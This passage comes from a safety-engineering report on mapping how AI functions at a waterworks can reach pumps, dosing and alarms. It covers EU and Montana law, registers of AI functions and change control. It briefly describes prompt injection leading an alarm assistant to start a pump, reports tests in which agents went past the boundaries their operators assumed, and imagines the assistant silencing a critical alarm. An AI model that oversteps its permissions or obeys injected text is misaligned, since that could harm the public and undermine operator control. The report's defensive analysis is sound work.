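| A, chlorine optimiser | May act by itself | C: it changes how often the trip must act | Allow only behind limits that the dosing controller enforces, with a minimum that rises in cold water |
| B, demand forecast | May act by itself, and is easy to overlook because it controls nothing directly | C, for its effect on chlorine; dry taps may not count | A rule about types of AI misses it. Allow only with a check against the live reservoir level |
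| C, pump failure prediction | May advise or act | C: it can delay the trip's test | Allow, but bar it from moving the dates of safety tests |
| D, alarm assistant | May advise; a person must decide | Arguably A2 if the works counts the alarm as a protection layer; C if that alarm has its own panel but D still advises on the pumps | Allow summaries. Bar it from sending commands and from being the only display of a safety alarm. Whether the operator catches its mistakes is a separate question |
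| E, security tool | May act by itself | C: it can block the operator's response | Bar it from disconnecting a dosing or pump controller without a person's approval |

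## How the law decides which AI is safety-relevant

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets a fixed rule for which uses of AI are high-risk. A company that sells AI for one of those uses must assess and reduce the risks, make sure the system performs accurately, and allow for human oversight.

Point 2 of the Act's Annex III lists as high-risk any AI intended as a "safety component" in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. According to Recital 55, in the Act's preamble, these systems are included because their failure could endanger lives on a large scale and disrupt social and economic life. Point 2 does not cover trains and aircraft, but AI in them can be high-risk under the Act's separate rules for regulated products.

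### Three conditions and four exceptions

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which came out on 19 May, explain how the Commission reads point 2. An AI system is high-risk only if it meets all of these conditions:

1. Its provider, usually the vendor, intends it as a safety component.
2. It serves the management and operation of one of the listed kinds of infrastructure.
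3. Its user is a "critical entity", an organisation that a member state has formally identified under the EU's Critical Entities Resilience Directive.

The last condition concerns the operator rather than the AI. The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* notes that the same system falls outside the category when an operator without that status uses it. For example, if two towns ran identical chlorine optimisers but only one town's operator had the status, only that town's system would be high-risk.

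The first condition is the hardest to apply. Under Article 3(14), a component is a safety component if it fulfils a safety function, or if its failure would endanger people's health and safety or property. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended this definition in July 2026 so that a component fulfils a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate such risks. The amendment did not change the part about failure.

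For infrastructure, the Commission lists six safety functions: detecting dangerous situations, detecting the need for maintenance, preventing harm, limiting it, mitigating its consequences, and supervising another safety system. It expects the AI to directly protect the infrastructure's "physical integrity" and excludes AI that only informs, supports, organises or optimises. Anyone classifying a system should also consider whether a backup could prevent the harm.

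Article 6(3) lets a vendor exempt a listed system that does only minor work. To qualify, the system must carry out a narrow procedural task, improve work that a person has finished, detect patterns in past decisions, or prepare for someone else's assessment. McCann FitzGerald expects these exceptions to matter little for infrastructure, because a system that directly protects equipment does more than any of them allows.

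D couldn't use the exceptions either. It leaves out alarms, and the Commission does not accept ranking or hiding material as a procedural task. It also recommends restarting pumps, and the Commission does not accept a specific recommendation as preparation. A vendor cannot avoid the category just by requiring a person's approval. However, D would need an exception only if it were a safety component.

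### When the duties start

The European Union has postponed the start of the duties for infrastructure AI from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 because the technical standards and the national authorities weren't ready. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the new date is in the amended Article 113.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* still appear to be a draft. The Commission invited comments until 23 July and, according to the compliance company Secure Privacy, planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026. None seems to have come out by early December. Even the final version won't be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. The draft also predates the July amendment to the definition it explains.

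Many systems will be exempt from the duties for years because they are already in use. According to McCann FitzGerald, a high-risk system in use before 2 December 2027 is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems used by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption covers a whole type and model, so a vendor that lawfully sells one copy before the cut-off can keep selling the same design afterwards without new obligations. The regulation's recital on the exemption doesn't settle whether a plant that retrains a model every month is significantly changing its design.

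### The Commission's own examples

The draft gives examples for each sector, which are more informative than the definitions.

| Use of AI | High-risk? | The Commission's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring traffic and adjusting traffic lights | Yes | It limits harm to road users |
| Analysing traffic flow without directly triggering changes | No | Traffic systems can function without it |
| Acting as a pressure sensor in a drinking-water network | Yes | It meets the definition of a safety component |
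| Predicting sewer overflows that affect drinking water | Yes | It meets the definition of a safety component |
| Spotting heavy objects on weak bridges | Yes | A missed object could lead to a collapse |
| Translating between a transport control centre and drivers | Yes | Communication contributes to safety |
| Detecting grid anomalies to support decisions on stability or shutdown | Yes | None given |
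| Predicting maintenance needs on roads or gas pipelines | No | Other safeguards remain in place |
| Forecasting energy demand | No | Other systems handle the core safety functions |
| Warning a grid control room of likely outages | No | It is a precaution, and the operator decides what to do |
| Monitoring grid networks for cyberattacks | No | Its only purpose is cybersecurity |

Some of the Commission's reasons conflict. It excludes predictive maintenance for roads partly because roads can function without it. Bridges can also function without the heavy-object detector, but the Commission treats this as a sign that the detector is an additional safety component, like an emergency button.

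The reason for leaving out outage warnings is also incomplete, because it doesn't address missed warnings, which are more serious than false ones. The Commission correctly notes that a false warning would not create an outage, but if the control room has come to expect warnings, a missed one could mean that nobody switches the load in time. In its chapter on regulated products, the Commission does count missed detections (false negatives) as failures.

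#### One anomaly detector, two descriptions

AI that detects anomalies in the grid is high-risk when it monitors the grid and supports decisions about "critical functions", such as distributing load, keeping the grid stable or shutting parts of it down. If engineers instead use its findings to improve the grid later, it is not high-risk.

It makes sense to exclude an analysis that no one reads until a month later, since it can't cause a bad shutdown in the meantime. But the Commission also excludes detectors that flag anomalies during operation for a person to check, because they only enrich that person's decision-making. It is hard to see how enriching an operator's decision differs from supporting it.

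Suppose a vendor sells a detector that flags unusual voltage patterns, and an operator decides whether to disconnect a line. The product is high-risk if the vendor writes in its brochure that it "supports shutdown decisions", but probably not if the vendor writes that it "highlights anomalies for expert review", even though the model, the screen and the line are the same in both cases.

The Commission considers the instructions, contracts, sales material and technical documents together, so a disclaimer in the small print won't help a vendor whose advertising promotes the high-risk use. Market surveillance authorities also supervise the vendor's assessment. These checks can catch a vendor who describes the product inconsistently, but not one who consistently chooses the milder description.

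#### A forecast that can affect grid stability

A grid has to keep supply and demand in balance from moment to moment. One of the Commission's examples is an AI that forecasts imbalances, for instance for every 15 minutes, under a person's supervision. The Commission describes what could go wrong with it:

1. The forecast is wrong and misleads grid staff and electricity traders.
2. They run the wrong power stations or make the wrong trades.
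3. The grid becomes less stable.
4. The electricity supply malfunctions.

The AI forecast can lead to an interruption of service, and a map of how AI outputs affect service would include it. But the Commission leaves the forecast out of the high-risk category "due to lack of a direct link" with potential harm.

This legal decision is defensible because several people and markets come between the forecast and the blackout, and any of them might correct the error. But it would be a poor reason for a grid operator to stop tracing the forecast's effects, because the safeguards are in those intermediate links and the operator has to find out whether they work. Jim's charging-station forecast in the suppliers' briefing reached the feeder through this kind of chain.

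### Why the Commission wants a narrow test

Complying with the rules for high-risk AI is expensive. The European Union says it made the July amendments partly because the compliance burden was "heavier than expected". It also worried that the old definition would cover more systems than their risks justified. Almost any software at a utility can influence a pump in some way. If that were enough to make software high-risk, a vendor would have to follow the same legal procedure for a demand forecast as for a system that shuts down a burning data centre. Small vendors might leave the market, and the authorities would have less time for the dangerous systems.

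A test based on intended purpose is also one that a vendor can apply. The vendor has to classify the product before selling it, often without knowing which plants will use it. B can leave the invented town dry by 11.20 because the reservoir is small, but staff at a works with three days of storage would have plenty of time to correct the same forecast. The vendor knows what the forecast is for, but it can't know the size of every customer's reservoir.

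Plants already have trips, relief valves and other safeguards. The gas-pipeline example is out of scope because the existing safety systems keep working independently of the maintenance tool. When safety systems are independent in this way, extra legal requirements for the tool would add little safety.

It isn't true of C, which can delay the trip's test. A vendor relying on the gas-pipeline example would have to assume the trip was independent, and only the works could find out that it wasn't.

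### The half of the definition that the draft leaves out

The second half of the Act's definition covers the consequences of failure, and the European Commission applies it fully to regulated products. For example, AI that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently is meant to save energy, which is not a safety function. But the Commission counts it as a safety component if a fault in the AI could produce carbon monoxide or cause a fire or explosion. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* notes that this part of the definition includes systems that seem at first to have nothing to do with safety.

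A is very similar. Its purpose is to save chlorine, and a fault can make people ill. In the infrastructure chapter, however, the Commission counts AI as a safety component only if it performs one of the six safety functions, so A's failures don't affect this classification unless A also has a protective purpose.

The Commission applies the failure test to regulated products, even though the rule for them also contains the word "intended". This weakens the defense it could offer here, that Annex III covers only AI *intended* as a safety component. The July amendment also kept the failure test, without an exception for infrastructure. A vendor that relies on the draft to keep A out of the high-risk category is therefore taking a legal risk, particularly if people fall ill.

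The phrase "physical integrity" is also a problem because water with too little chlorine can make a town ill without damaging any pipe or pump. If the phrase is read literally, the infrastructure chapter could exclude even an AI that its vendor sells specifically to prevent underdosing. The sewer-overflow example suggests that the Commission doesn't intend such a literal reading, and it should say so in the final guidelines.

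### A legal class is not a map

Even with those repairs, the high-risk category would be a poor substitute for tracing routes. The Commission doesn't offer it as one, since the guidelines only cover whether an AI system is high-risk. But a company's lawyers might draw up a list of high-risk systems, and its engineers might mistake it for a list of everything that can affect the plant.

At the works, that list might contain only A, or nothing, although all five functions have routes to the equipment. It is especially easy to leave out AI that can interrupt service. The Commission excludes the traffic-flow tool even though the tool "may affect the availability of services", and recital 55 lists disruption among the reasons for the category.

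The law also has only limited ways to deal with AI functions that interact. The law firm Arthur Cox explains that the Commission would assess several linked systems as one if their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence a decision. This stops a vendor from splitting a high-risk product into harmless-looking parts. It is unlikely to help when a plant buys a forecast from one company and an alarm assistant from another. Neither vendor intends the two to work together, so neither will check whether the assistant might leave out the alarm that protects the town when the forecast is wrong.

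An operator can also change a product's legal status by using it differently. If the works connected D to the pumps and relied on it to stop them in an emergency, that new purpose could make D high-risk, and the works could take on the provider's obligations. The works would notice the change only if it tracked what D was doing.

The map has to come before the classification, as with TR 5469's usage levels. The European Commission names system architecture and "failure modes and effects" as the key evidence for the failure test, and a map contains much of both. An operator can give its vendor the relevant part of the map. The operator can also require high-risk compliance in the purchase contract, whether or not the state has designated it as a critical entity.

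### Montana starts from control

Montana's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) requires whoever uses a critical AI system to write a reasonable risk management policy when critical infrastructure is "controlled in whole or in part" by that system. The policy must take account of a recognised framework, such as NIST's. Most of the act limits the power of state and local government to restrict private computing.

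This approach is closer to tracing how an AI's decisions could reach a physical process. The duty falls on the operator, who knows the plant, and control "in part" could cover an optimiser however its vendor describes it. A system that sets the chlorine dose without anyone's approval would probably qualify.

The definitions then remove much of this coverage. An AI system is critical only if it makes a "consequential decision", a term the act never defines, or is a substantial factor in one. The act excludes procedural and preparatory tasks in much the same words as the EU, and it excludes cybersecurity tools by name. It also excludes technology that answers questions or makes recommendations in natural language, if an acceptable use policy forbids unlawful content. D could easily meet that condition, but a ban on unlawful content would not stop it from leaving out an alarm.

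The duty is light because the operator writes the policy after deploying the AI, can use a plan prepared under federal requirements, and faces no penalty under the act. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* reports that the original bill also required operators to be able to disable the AI's control and return to human control within a reasonable time, but legislators removed this. That requirement would have been more useful for mapping AI decisions to physical processes, because an operator has to find out what an AI controls before disconnecting it from a plant.

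Other states have considered similar laws. The *Ohio Right to Compute Act*, a bill that a state House committee has reported, would also require risk management policies for AI-controlled infrastructure. Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US, as Electricity Bills Skyrocket* mentions right-to-compute bills in New Hampshire and South Dakota.

### The verdict on the five functions

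Suppose the works is a critical entity in the EU and an identical works counts as a critical infrastructure facility in Montana. If the vendor of A describes it as a way to save chlorine, probably none of the five functions is high-risk under the Commission's draft. Montana's test probably covers A and might cover B.

| Function | EU draft guidelines | Montana's act | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, chlorine optimiser | Probably out, as an optimiser. The Act's failure test points the other way | Probably in, if setting a dose is a "consequential decision" | Treat it as high-risk and put the requirements in the purchase contract |
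| B, demand forecast | Out, like the energy-demand forecast | Unclear. It strongly influences the pump schedule, but may count as preparatory | Map it as able to interrupt service and change the process, whatever its legal class |
| C, pump failure prediction | Probably out, as predictive maintenance, although the trip it relies on is not independent of it | Doubtful, since it influences dates and not controls | Tell the vendor about the trip test, and keep that test on fixed dates |
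| D, alarm assistant | Probably out, as informational, but the translation tool is a precedent for including it | Out, if it has the right acceptable use policy | Map it as a link between the alarms and the operator |
| E, security tool | Out, as cybersecurity | Out, as cybersecurity | Map it as able to disconnect a controller, which neither law considers |

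## Keeping a register of AI functions and reviewing every change

Hazard reviews, STPA studies, fixed rules and legal tests can't help with an AI function that nobody at the works knows about. They also go out of date. If D's vendor adds a feature, the existing analysis will describe a version the works no longer runs.

People who see this mainly as a governance problem start with a register of every AI function in the plant. Each entry lists the function's owner and the changes that would require the entry to be reviewed again. The register also shows which functions can affect physical processes and safety systems, and includes the details staff need to keep it accurate.

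*Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), cites a precedent from the 1990s, when utilities gradually connected their systems to the internet; they have struggled with cyber threats ever since. The paper argues for acting now because fixing problems could become prohibitively expensive once AI is built into infrastructure. The works can describe five functions in a day or two, but it would need far longer to untangle fifty that had come to rely on one another.

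### The fields, filled in for the alarm assistant

The register has one row per function, so a product with three kinds of output gets three rows. D's row below describes the works before anyone fits the relay, float switch or separate alarm panel that the earlier reviews recommended.

| Field | What to record | Entry for D |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | A named person who can switch the function off | The shift manager |
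| Output | What it produces, and when | A summary of each burst of alarms, with recommended actions |
| Data sources | Every input, and the system it comes from | The alarm server, including operators' acknowledgements |
| Write permissions | Everything its account can change | None |
| Who acts on it | The role, and how many people are on shift | The operator, who is alone at night |
| Route and worst result | The chain from output to equipment | D recommends a restart, the operator starts the main pumps, and undisinfected water leaves the works. Or D omits the low-level alarm, nobody starts the pumps, and the town runs dry |
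| What stands in the way | Each safeguard, and any AI function that can remove it | The alarm horn and the full alarm list on the next screen |
| Time to harm | How long staff have once they could notice the error | None after a restart without chlorine; eighty minutes after a missed low-level alarm on a hot morning |
| Fallback | How staff work without it | The full alarm list |
| Change triggers | Events that reopen the row | A new permission, model version or alarm source, or any change to the full alarm screen |

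The owner should come from operations, because an IT manager can tell whether D is running but not whether the night shift can manage without it.

The team can easily overestimate time to harm if it counts from B's afternoon forecast instead of from the low-level alarm the next morning. Once the right figure is in the register, the works can compare it with the time each safeguard needs. If a reservoir empties in eighty minutes, an engineer who lives an hour's drive away is a poor safeguard because the drive takes up most of that time.

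Naming the other AI functions in the safeguards field takes a little more work but makes later changes easier to review. For example, B's row lists the low-level alarm and notes that D summarises it. Whoever changes D can then search the register for D's name and find that B's row needs to be reviewed again.

### An update that lets D acknowledge alarms

At the works, a new alarm flashes on the screen and sounds a horn until the operator acknowledges it. D's vendor announces that D can now acknowledge duplicate and nuisance alarms by itself, which saves operators many clicks. The feature doesn't control any pumps or valves, so a busy manager might well approve it without a meeting.

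On the hot morning, the low-level alarm sounds at ten. Operators have dismissed false low-level alarms for a month, so D classes this one as a nuisance and acknowledges it, which silences the horn. D also treats acknowledged alarms as resolved, a flaw the STPA team found, so its next summary leaves the alarm out. The alarm is still on the full list but no longer flashes, and the taps run dry at 11.20.

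The update changes six of the ten fields:

| Field | Entry after the update | Review that follows |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Summaries, recommendations and acknowledgements | Reclassify D, which is now closed-loop where alarms are concerned |
| Write permissions | Can acknowledge any alarm | Check on the alarm server which alarms D's account can reach |
| Who acts on it | The operator acts on recommendations; nobody approves acknowledgements | Decide which acknowledgements need a person |
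| Route and worst result | D silences the low-level alarm, the operator doesn't act, and the town runs dry | Add the new command to the STPA control structure and go through its four types of unsafe action |
| What stands in the way | Only the full alarm list, where the alarm no longer flashes | Reopen every HAZOP row that relies on an alarm, and recalculate its LOPA credit |
| Fallback | The full alarm list, once an operator has restored whatever D acknowledged | Practise this on a night shift |

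The update could also make the separate panel that the hazard-review team wanted for the high-chlorine alarm ineffective. If an acknowledgement applies across the whole alarm system, D can silence that panel too.

The works could accept part of the feature by letting D acknowledge only alarms that no safeguard depends on, with the alarm server enforcing the list. The vendor would first have to stop D from treating those alarms as resolved. Until then the feature should stay off, which is possible only if the vendor provides a switch. CISA and its partners advise operators to specify with the vendor when AI features can be on or off, and to keep control of the switch. They also want vendors to tell customers about any sign that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action.

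A vendor that runs D on its own servers may still change the model without telling anyone. The works can catch some of these changes by saving the sixty alarms from the 3 a.m. power dip and giving them to D again every week. If the vendor has switched off D's randomness, a different summary means something has changed. If not, staff can run the test several times each week and compare how often the summary mentions the dosing pump. An unchanged result doesn't rule out a change, since a new version may behave differently only on other alarms.

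### Why permissions need their own field

An AI agent chooses its own steps and carries them out with tools, such as a database search or a command to a control system. Its permissions limit what it can do, so the worst result depends on them rather than on its intended purpose.

Suppose the engineer who installs D gives it the operator's account because that account can already read the alarms. The account can also start pumps. The vendor's description of D as an alarm assistant is still accurate, but D could now start a main pump without chlorine if it misreads an alarm or follows an instruction that an intruder has hidden in text it reads (prompt injection).

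Keirsten Brager's *AI Change Management for Utilities* (2026), an article for power companies from the consultancy Ampyx Cyber, describes tests in 2026 in which agents went past boundaries that their operators had assumed were in place. The person who fills in this field should therefore log in to a test system with D's account and try to start a pump.

What an AI function can affect depends on more than its own account's rights. Brager asks where an agent can inherit the privileges of the person using it. Connected tools matter too. Suppose D can file maintenance requests, and the maintenance software automatically takes a pump out of service when it receives an urgent one. D can then stop a pump without having any rights over the pumps.

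Agents also need their own accounts so that the logs show which actions they took. CISA and its partners recommend logging AI decisions under an identity distinct from ordinary user and machine accounts. If D acknowledges the low-level alarm under the operator's name, investigators will at first attribute the action to the operator.

### Finding functions that nobody registered

A list compiled from purchase orders will miss AI embedded in other products. CISA and its partners warn that some industrial devices now come with AI built in and may need an internet connection to work. That connection helps an operator find them. The agencies recommend collecting network logs for AI services and tracking which device or account sends data out. For example, if a pump controller contacts its manufacturer's server every night, the operator should find out why.

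The works can also search for AI functions by starting from the equipment, since the alarm server and the controllers may record which accounts have sent them commands. Any account that nobody can explain should have a row in the register, at least until someone shows that AI isn't using it.

CISA and its partners also want vendors to explain where they host their AI models and to supply a software bill of materials, which lists the components inside a product. This list can show that a new version of the scheduling software contains a neural network, but not that the network's output decides when the pumps run. The agencies set the same minimum contents for the list whether or not the software uses AI, though a cybersecurity working group of the G7 countries has discussed adding details specific to AI.

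NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from 2023, covers similar topics for organisations of every kind. Its four functions are Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Govern includes keeping an inventory of AI systems. Under Map, an organisation records what a system is for, where it will run, the limits of its knowledge, how people will use and oversee its output, the risks of components from other companies, and whom the system could affect. An operator who worked through Map carefully would fill in much of the register. But because the framework is written for banks and hospitals as well as waterworks, the operator could finish without recording which setpoint an output can change.

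NIST is working on a version of its AI Risk Management Framework for critical infrastructure. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), a short concept note from April, outlines that version. Its examples include optimisers that degrade gracefully and alert a supervisor when conditions worsen, and monitoring systems that staff check for conditions outside the range engineers have verified. Both ideas would help with A in January. NIST's *Concept Note* page invites operators to join a group that gives feedback on the work, but no draft seems to have come out by early December.

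NIST released a draft of its revised guide to operational technology in September and took comments until 30 November. The announcement lists expanded guidelines on asset management and network monitoring, which would help an operator build a register, but it does not list AI among the changes.

### Drift, and when to switch back

An AI function can get worse without any update. Its model can lose accuracy when it receives data unlike its training data, which is called model drift. CISA and its partners note that changes to the plant's process can also affect the model's performance. They ask operators to log the AI's inputs and outputs, and to set thresholds at which the plant returns to non-AI control.

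A threshold on B's forecast errors could give staff three more hours to fix the pumps if they fail to start. Suppose the logs show that B's hourly forecasts are normally within 100 cubic metres of the town's real demand, and the works sets the threshold at 150. On the hot morning the pumps are off from six o'clock, so the fall in the reservoir equals the town's demand. By seven it has fallen by 750 cubic metres instead of the 500 B forecast. The control system drops B's schedule and starts both pumps while the reservoir still holds 3,250 cubic metres. If the pumps fail to start, staff have four hours and twenty minutes to fix them, compared with eighty minutes from the low-level alarm.

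Thresholds are harder to set when a wrong output looks normal. For an AI that predicts maintenance, the agencies suggest a statistical check that flags unusual predictions of downtime, which would catch a sudden rise in predicted failures. But C's rating of pump 2 as healthy in March would not stand out, because C rates most pumps healthy most of the time. A's setpoint of 0.6 in cold water would not stand out either, because A uses that setpoint every summer.

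For these two functions, the works needs evidence from outside the model. It can compare C's ratings with what the crew finds when it opens a pump. It can compare A's setpoint with the dose a chemist's table gives for the water temperature, measured with a second thermometer.

CISA and its partners also advise comparing an AI system's false alarms with the number of real events. Suppose engineers connect laptops to controllers 200 times a year, E mistakes 1% of these connections for attacks, and a real attack comes once in ten years. Over ten years, E would block engineers 20 times and, if it catches every attack, an attacker once. About 95% of its disconnections would be mistakes, even though it classifies 99% of engineers' connections correctly.

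### What the power grid's rules catch

North American power companies have kept something like a register for years. Two of NERC's mandatory Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards cover inventory and change.

CIP-002 requires a company to identify the computer systems whose failure or misuse could affect the high-voltage grid within 15 minutes, and to rate each one high, medium or low impact. CIP-010 requires a configuration baseline for the high- and medium-impact systems. Under the current version, CIP-010-4, the baseline must include the operating system or firmware, commercial and open-source software, custom software, open network ports and security patches. Before changing any of these, the company must work out which security controls the change could affect.

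Brager argues in Ampyx Cyber's article that AI can change without going through this process. A vendor may switch on a new feature in a product the company approved two years ago. An employee may connect an approved tool to a new data source. A model update may alter the recommendation on an operator's screen.

The third case is hard to catch because the baseline records the company's operating system, software, ports and patches, and none of these change when a vendor replaces the model on its own servers. Staff who compare the system with its baseline will correctly report no change, even though the model's recommendations may differ from those of the night before.

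Brager's follow-up article for Ampyx Cyber, *AI Change Control and NERC CIP* (2026), proposes seven kinds of change that should reopen a decision: a new account, wider permissions, newly connected systems or data, a new model version, a change to a human approval step, a vendor-managed feature, and a software update. D's new ability to acknowledge alarms matches at least three, so a company using the list would be unlikely to miss it.

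All seven are changes to the AI or its connections, so the register also needs triggers for changes to the plant. B's forecast becomes more dangerous when pump 3 is away for repair, even though B hasn't changed. D also becomes more dangerous if somebody removes the second screen.

The rules are changing slowly. In March 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees NERC, approved a successor, CIP-010-5. FERC's order in the Federal Register (2026) describes an approach to change management that goes "beyond a baseline-only configuration", because virtual machines are no longer tied to particular servers. The new version should take effect on 1 July 2028 under NERC's timetable, but companies can adopt it sooner. IESO's *Standards Roadmap Milestone July 2026* (2026) gives the same date for two companion standards in Ontario. NERC wrote the revision with virtual machines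 in mind, and it may not address a model on a vendor's server.

The 15-minute test in CIP-002 is a bigger limit. It suits systems that control equipment directly, but a grid company's equivalent of B forecasts a day ahead and would probably fail the test. Advisory tools in the control room are harder to classify. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a paper from the Texas grid operator, describes machine learning that gives operators real-time recommendations at critical moments, and an operator could easily act on one within 15 minutes. As Brager says, some AI tools will fall outside the CIP rules and still carry operational risk. A grid company should keep those in its register too.

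FERC staff audited several companies in the year to September 2026 and found AI tools increasingly embedded in the networks these standards protect, according to Ampyx Cyber's *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings* (2026). The companies generally had the tools under control but differed in how they handled the tools' access.

### Products, decisions and paperwork

Anyone who has maintained a company's software list will suspect that a register of AI functions would soon be worthless. Entries in such lists typically give a product's name, version, supplier and approval date, and someone in compliance updates the version number once a year. An entry such as "Alarm assistant, version 4.1, approved" is accurate but is no use to the night operator.

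There is some support for this suspicion from the power grid. Ampyx Cyber reports that FERC's auditors found affiliates and contractors controlling several companies' power stations from a single place. Together the stations met the criteria for medium impact, but each company had rated its own systems low. The law requires these companies to classify their systems, and auditors check that they do, yet none had accounted for the combined control. FERC didn't attribute the problem to AI. The works could make the same mistake with B, C, D and E if it assessed each row separately.

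Part of the answer is to list outputs instead of products and to reject any row that doesn't state how the output could affect the physical process. Someone who has to write down how D's summary could affect a pump can't just copy the product brochure. Staff should also occasionally sort the register by safeguard and by data source, which makes it obvious if four rows rely on the low-level alarm or two depend on the same data archive.

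The works can keep the workload down by matching the review to the change. Security tools like E can receive new detection rules every day, and no team will meet every day to discuss them. A workable scheme might be:

- If a function gains a permission, loses an approval step or starts feeding another system, the team reviews it before the change goes live.
- If the vendor changes the model but not its permissions, staff repeat the saved tests and call the team only if the results differ.
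- If the vendor changes only E's detection rules, staff log the change. This is safe only as long as E can't disconnect a dosing or pump controller without a person's approval.

A function with no route to the equipment, such as a billing chatbot, needs just one line with the reason and the date.

Spot checks will show whether the register is still accurate. Once a month the shift manager could pick a row, compare the account's real permissions with the entry, and switch the function off for an hour on a quiet afternoon to see whether the fallback works. If staff can't find the full alarm list without D, the test has exposed a problem that no form would have revealed.

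The works still needs a hazard review or an STPA to fill in the route and the safeguards correctly. If the team writes "none" under C's route because C only proposes dates, that mistake will stay in the register for years. The benefits of a register are also unmeasured. CISA and its partners recommend an inventory without offering evidence that plants with one have fewer accidents, and the incidents Brager describes all happened outside the utility sector. The case for a register rests mostly on logic, since nobody can review a change to something they don't know they have. The case is still strong because a register costs so little.

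### The verdict on the five functions

All five functions need a full row, because each has a route to the equipment. They differ most in what should reopen the row.

| Function | Fallback | What reopens the row | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, chlorine optimiser | A fixed setpoint from the chemist's table | Retraining, a new sensor, a change in the river's condition | Can change the process. No retrained version goes live until it passes the cold-water tests |
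| B, demand forecast | A fixed schedule that fills the reservoir every night | A pump out of service, a new housing estate, a change to D or E | Can interrupt service and change the process. The works should drop the schedule when live demand departs from the forecast |
| C, pump failure prediction | Overhauls at fixed intervals | Any change to the work the crew does during an overhaul | Can weaken a safety system. The row should name the trip test, and the planner should see its date |
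| D, alarm assistant | The full alarm list | Any new permission or model version, or a change to the alarm screens | Can interrupt service and change the process through the operator. Acknowledging alarms stays off until the team has reviewed it |
| E, security tool | Alerts to staff, without disconnection | Any change to the list of devices it can disconnect | Can interrupt service. Its detection rules can change freely once dosing and pump controllers are off that list |

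## Why the mapping is often not done

Few operators have traced which equipment their AI functions can affect. Takepoint Research's *AI in OT Cybersecurity Industry Survey 2026* (2026) asked people who work in industrial cybersecurity whether their organisations had mapped which AI decisions could directly influence the process, the safety systems or continuity of operation. Only 11.9% had formally done this and reviewed the result, according to Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026).

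This appears to be the only survey that measures the mapping itself, but it does so only roughly. Nozomi Networks and BlastWave, which both sell security for industrial networks, sponsored it alongside the trade publication Industrial Cyber. Their press release gives no sample size. The anonymous online questionnaire took about five minutes, and respondents didn't have to name their company, so several people from one company could have answered.

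The 11.9% may understate how common mapping is among organisations that use AI, because a plant without AI has nothing to map. The most common use of AI in the survey was threat detection, at 33.8%. If both percentages count all respondents, and every organisation with a map uses AI, then at most about 35% of the organisations using AI have a map. Process-safety engineers may also have covered AI in a HAZOP without telling the security staff who filled in the survey.

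The survey figure could also be too high. The question covers only decisions that "directly" influence the plant, so someone at the invented works could answer yes after mapping function A and ignoring the other four. The survey is reasonable evidence that formal mapping is uncommon, but it doesn't show exactly how uncommon.

### AI that arrives without a project

Plants usually review new technology when somebody proposes to buy or build it. AI that arrives inside a vendor's product or an update may miss this review because nobody proposes it separately. The people who check suppliers are best placed to notice it, but few plants check thoroughly. *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that in the SANS Institute's 2026 survey of nearly 700 practitioners, only 20% had a fully working programme for managing risks from suppliers and other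 third parties. Yet 58% said they would shut down or be unable to operate within a year if their main automation vendor disappeared.

Staff also build AI themselves. *We've Seen This Movie*, an article by the security consultancy TrustedSec, describes a model that plant staff build and put into use. Downtime falls, but the company's security department doesn't know that the model exists or what it may recommend when a press develops faults. TrustedSec gives no figure for how often this happens. Drawing on a survey of utilities and oil and gas companies, S&P Global (2026) reports more generally that the spread of AI has not always been planned or well managed.

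### Departments that each see part of the route

B's forecast goes from an office server that the IT department runs to scheduling software that the control engineers maintain. The resulting pump schedule can empty a reservoir whose low-level alarm appears in the process-safety engineer's worksheet. The IT department can see that the file arrived, the control engineers can see that the pumps followed the schedule, and the process-safety engineer can see that the alarm works. No one has made a mistake, but they also have no reason to map the whole route from the forecast to the reservoir.

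Companies often don't bring IT and operational technology (OT) staff together. In a Cisco survey, 43% of respondents said that IT and OT worked together little or not at all, according to TechInformed. Security leaders surveyed by SANS reported that IT security staff have to attend 83% of their rehearsals of an OT cyber incident, but plant managers, engineers and operators have to attend only 58% (Zorz, 2026, *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack*).

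It may also be unclear who should start the mapping. At a 2024 workshop on AI in critical infrastructure, one participant called AI risk a "hot potato" that executives toss to each other, according to a write-up by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. In L.E.K. Consulting's *AI Breaks Out*, unclear ownership and oversight was one of the three barriers that energy companies named most often.

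Staff shortages can also make the mapping harder. A third of SANS survey respondents are using AI or automation to make up for possible shortages, and 68% said losing one or two key people would delay their incident response or put it at serious risk. Those key people are probably the only ones who could do the mapping, and the company may have bought the AI because they were already too busy.

### Incomplete equipment lists

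Listing the AI in a plant's devices is hard without a list of the devices. *Even with OT network visibility, critical infrastructure operators struggle with legacy equipment* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 68% of critical infrastructure leaders couldn't see every asset connected to their networks. Alcock (2026), who works for the network security vendor Fortinet, reports in *Only 14% of business leaders have full OT visibility* that 14% can see all of their operational technology (OT). *OT Security in 2026* (Kraus, 2026) reports that 57% of organisations in Germany, 54% in the United States and 33% elsewhere have fully automated equipment inventories.

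These numbers measure different things, and a company can have a good inventory that it partly maintains by hand. They also count devices, while B is a file that moves between two computers that may both be in the inventory.

An incomplete inventory need not stop the mapping from starting, though. Staff at the works know where the main pumps and dosing pumps are, and can trace commands back from them, as STPA and CCE do.

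### IT standards and voluntary advice

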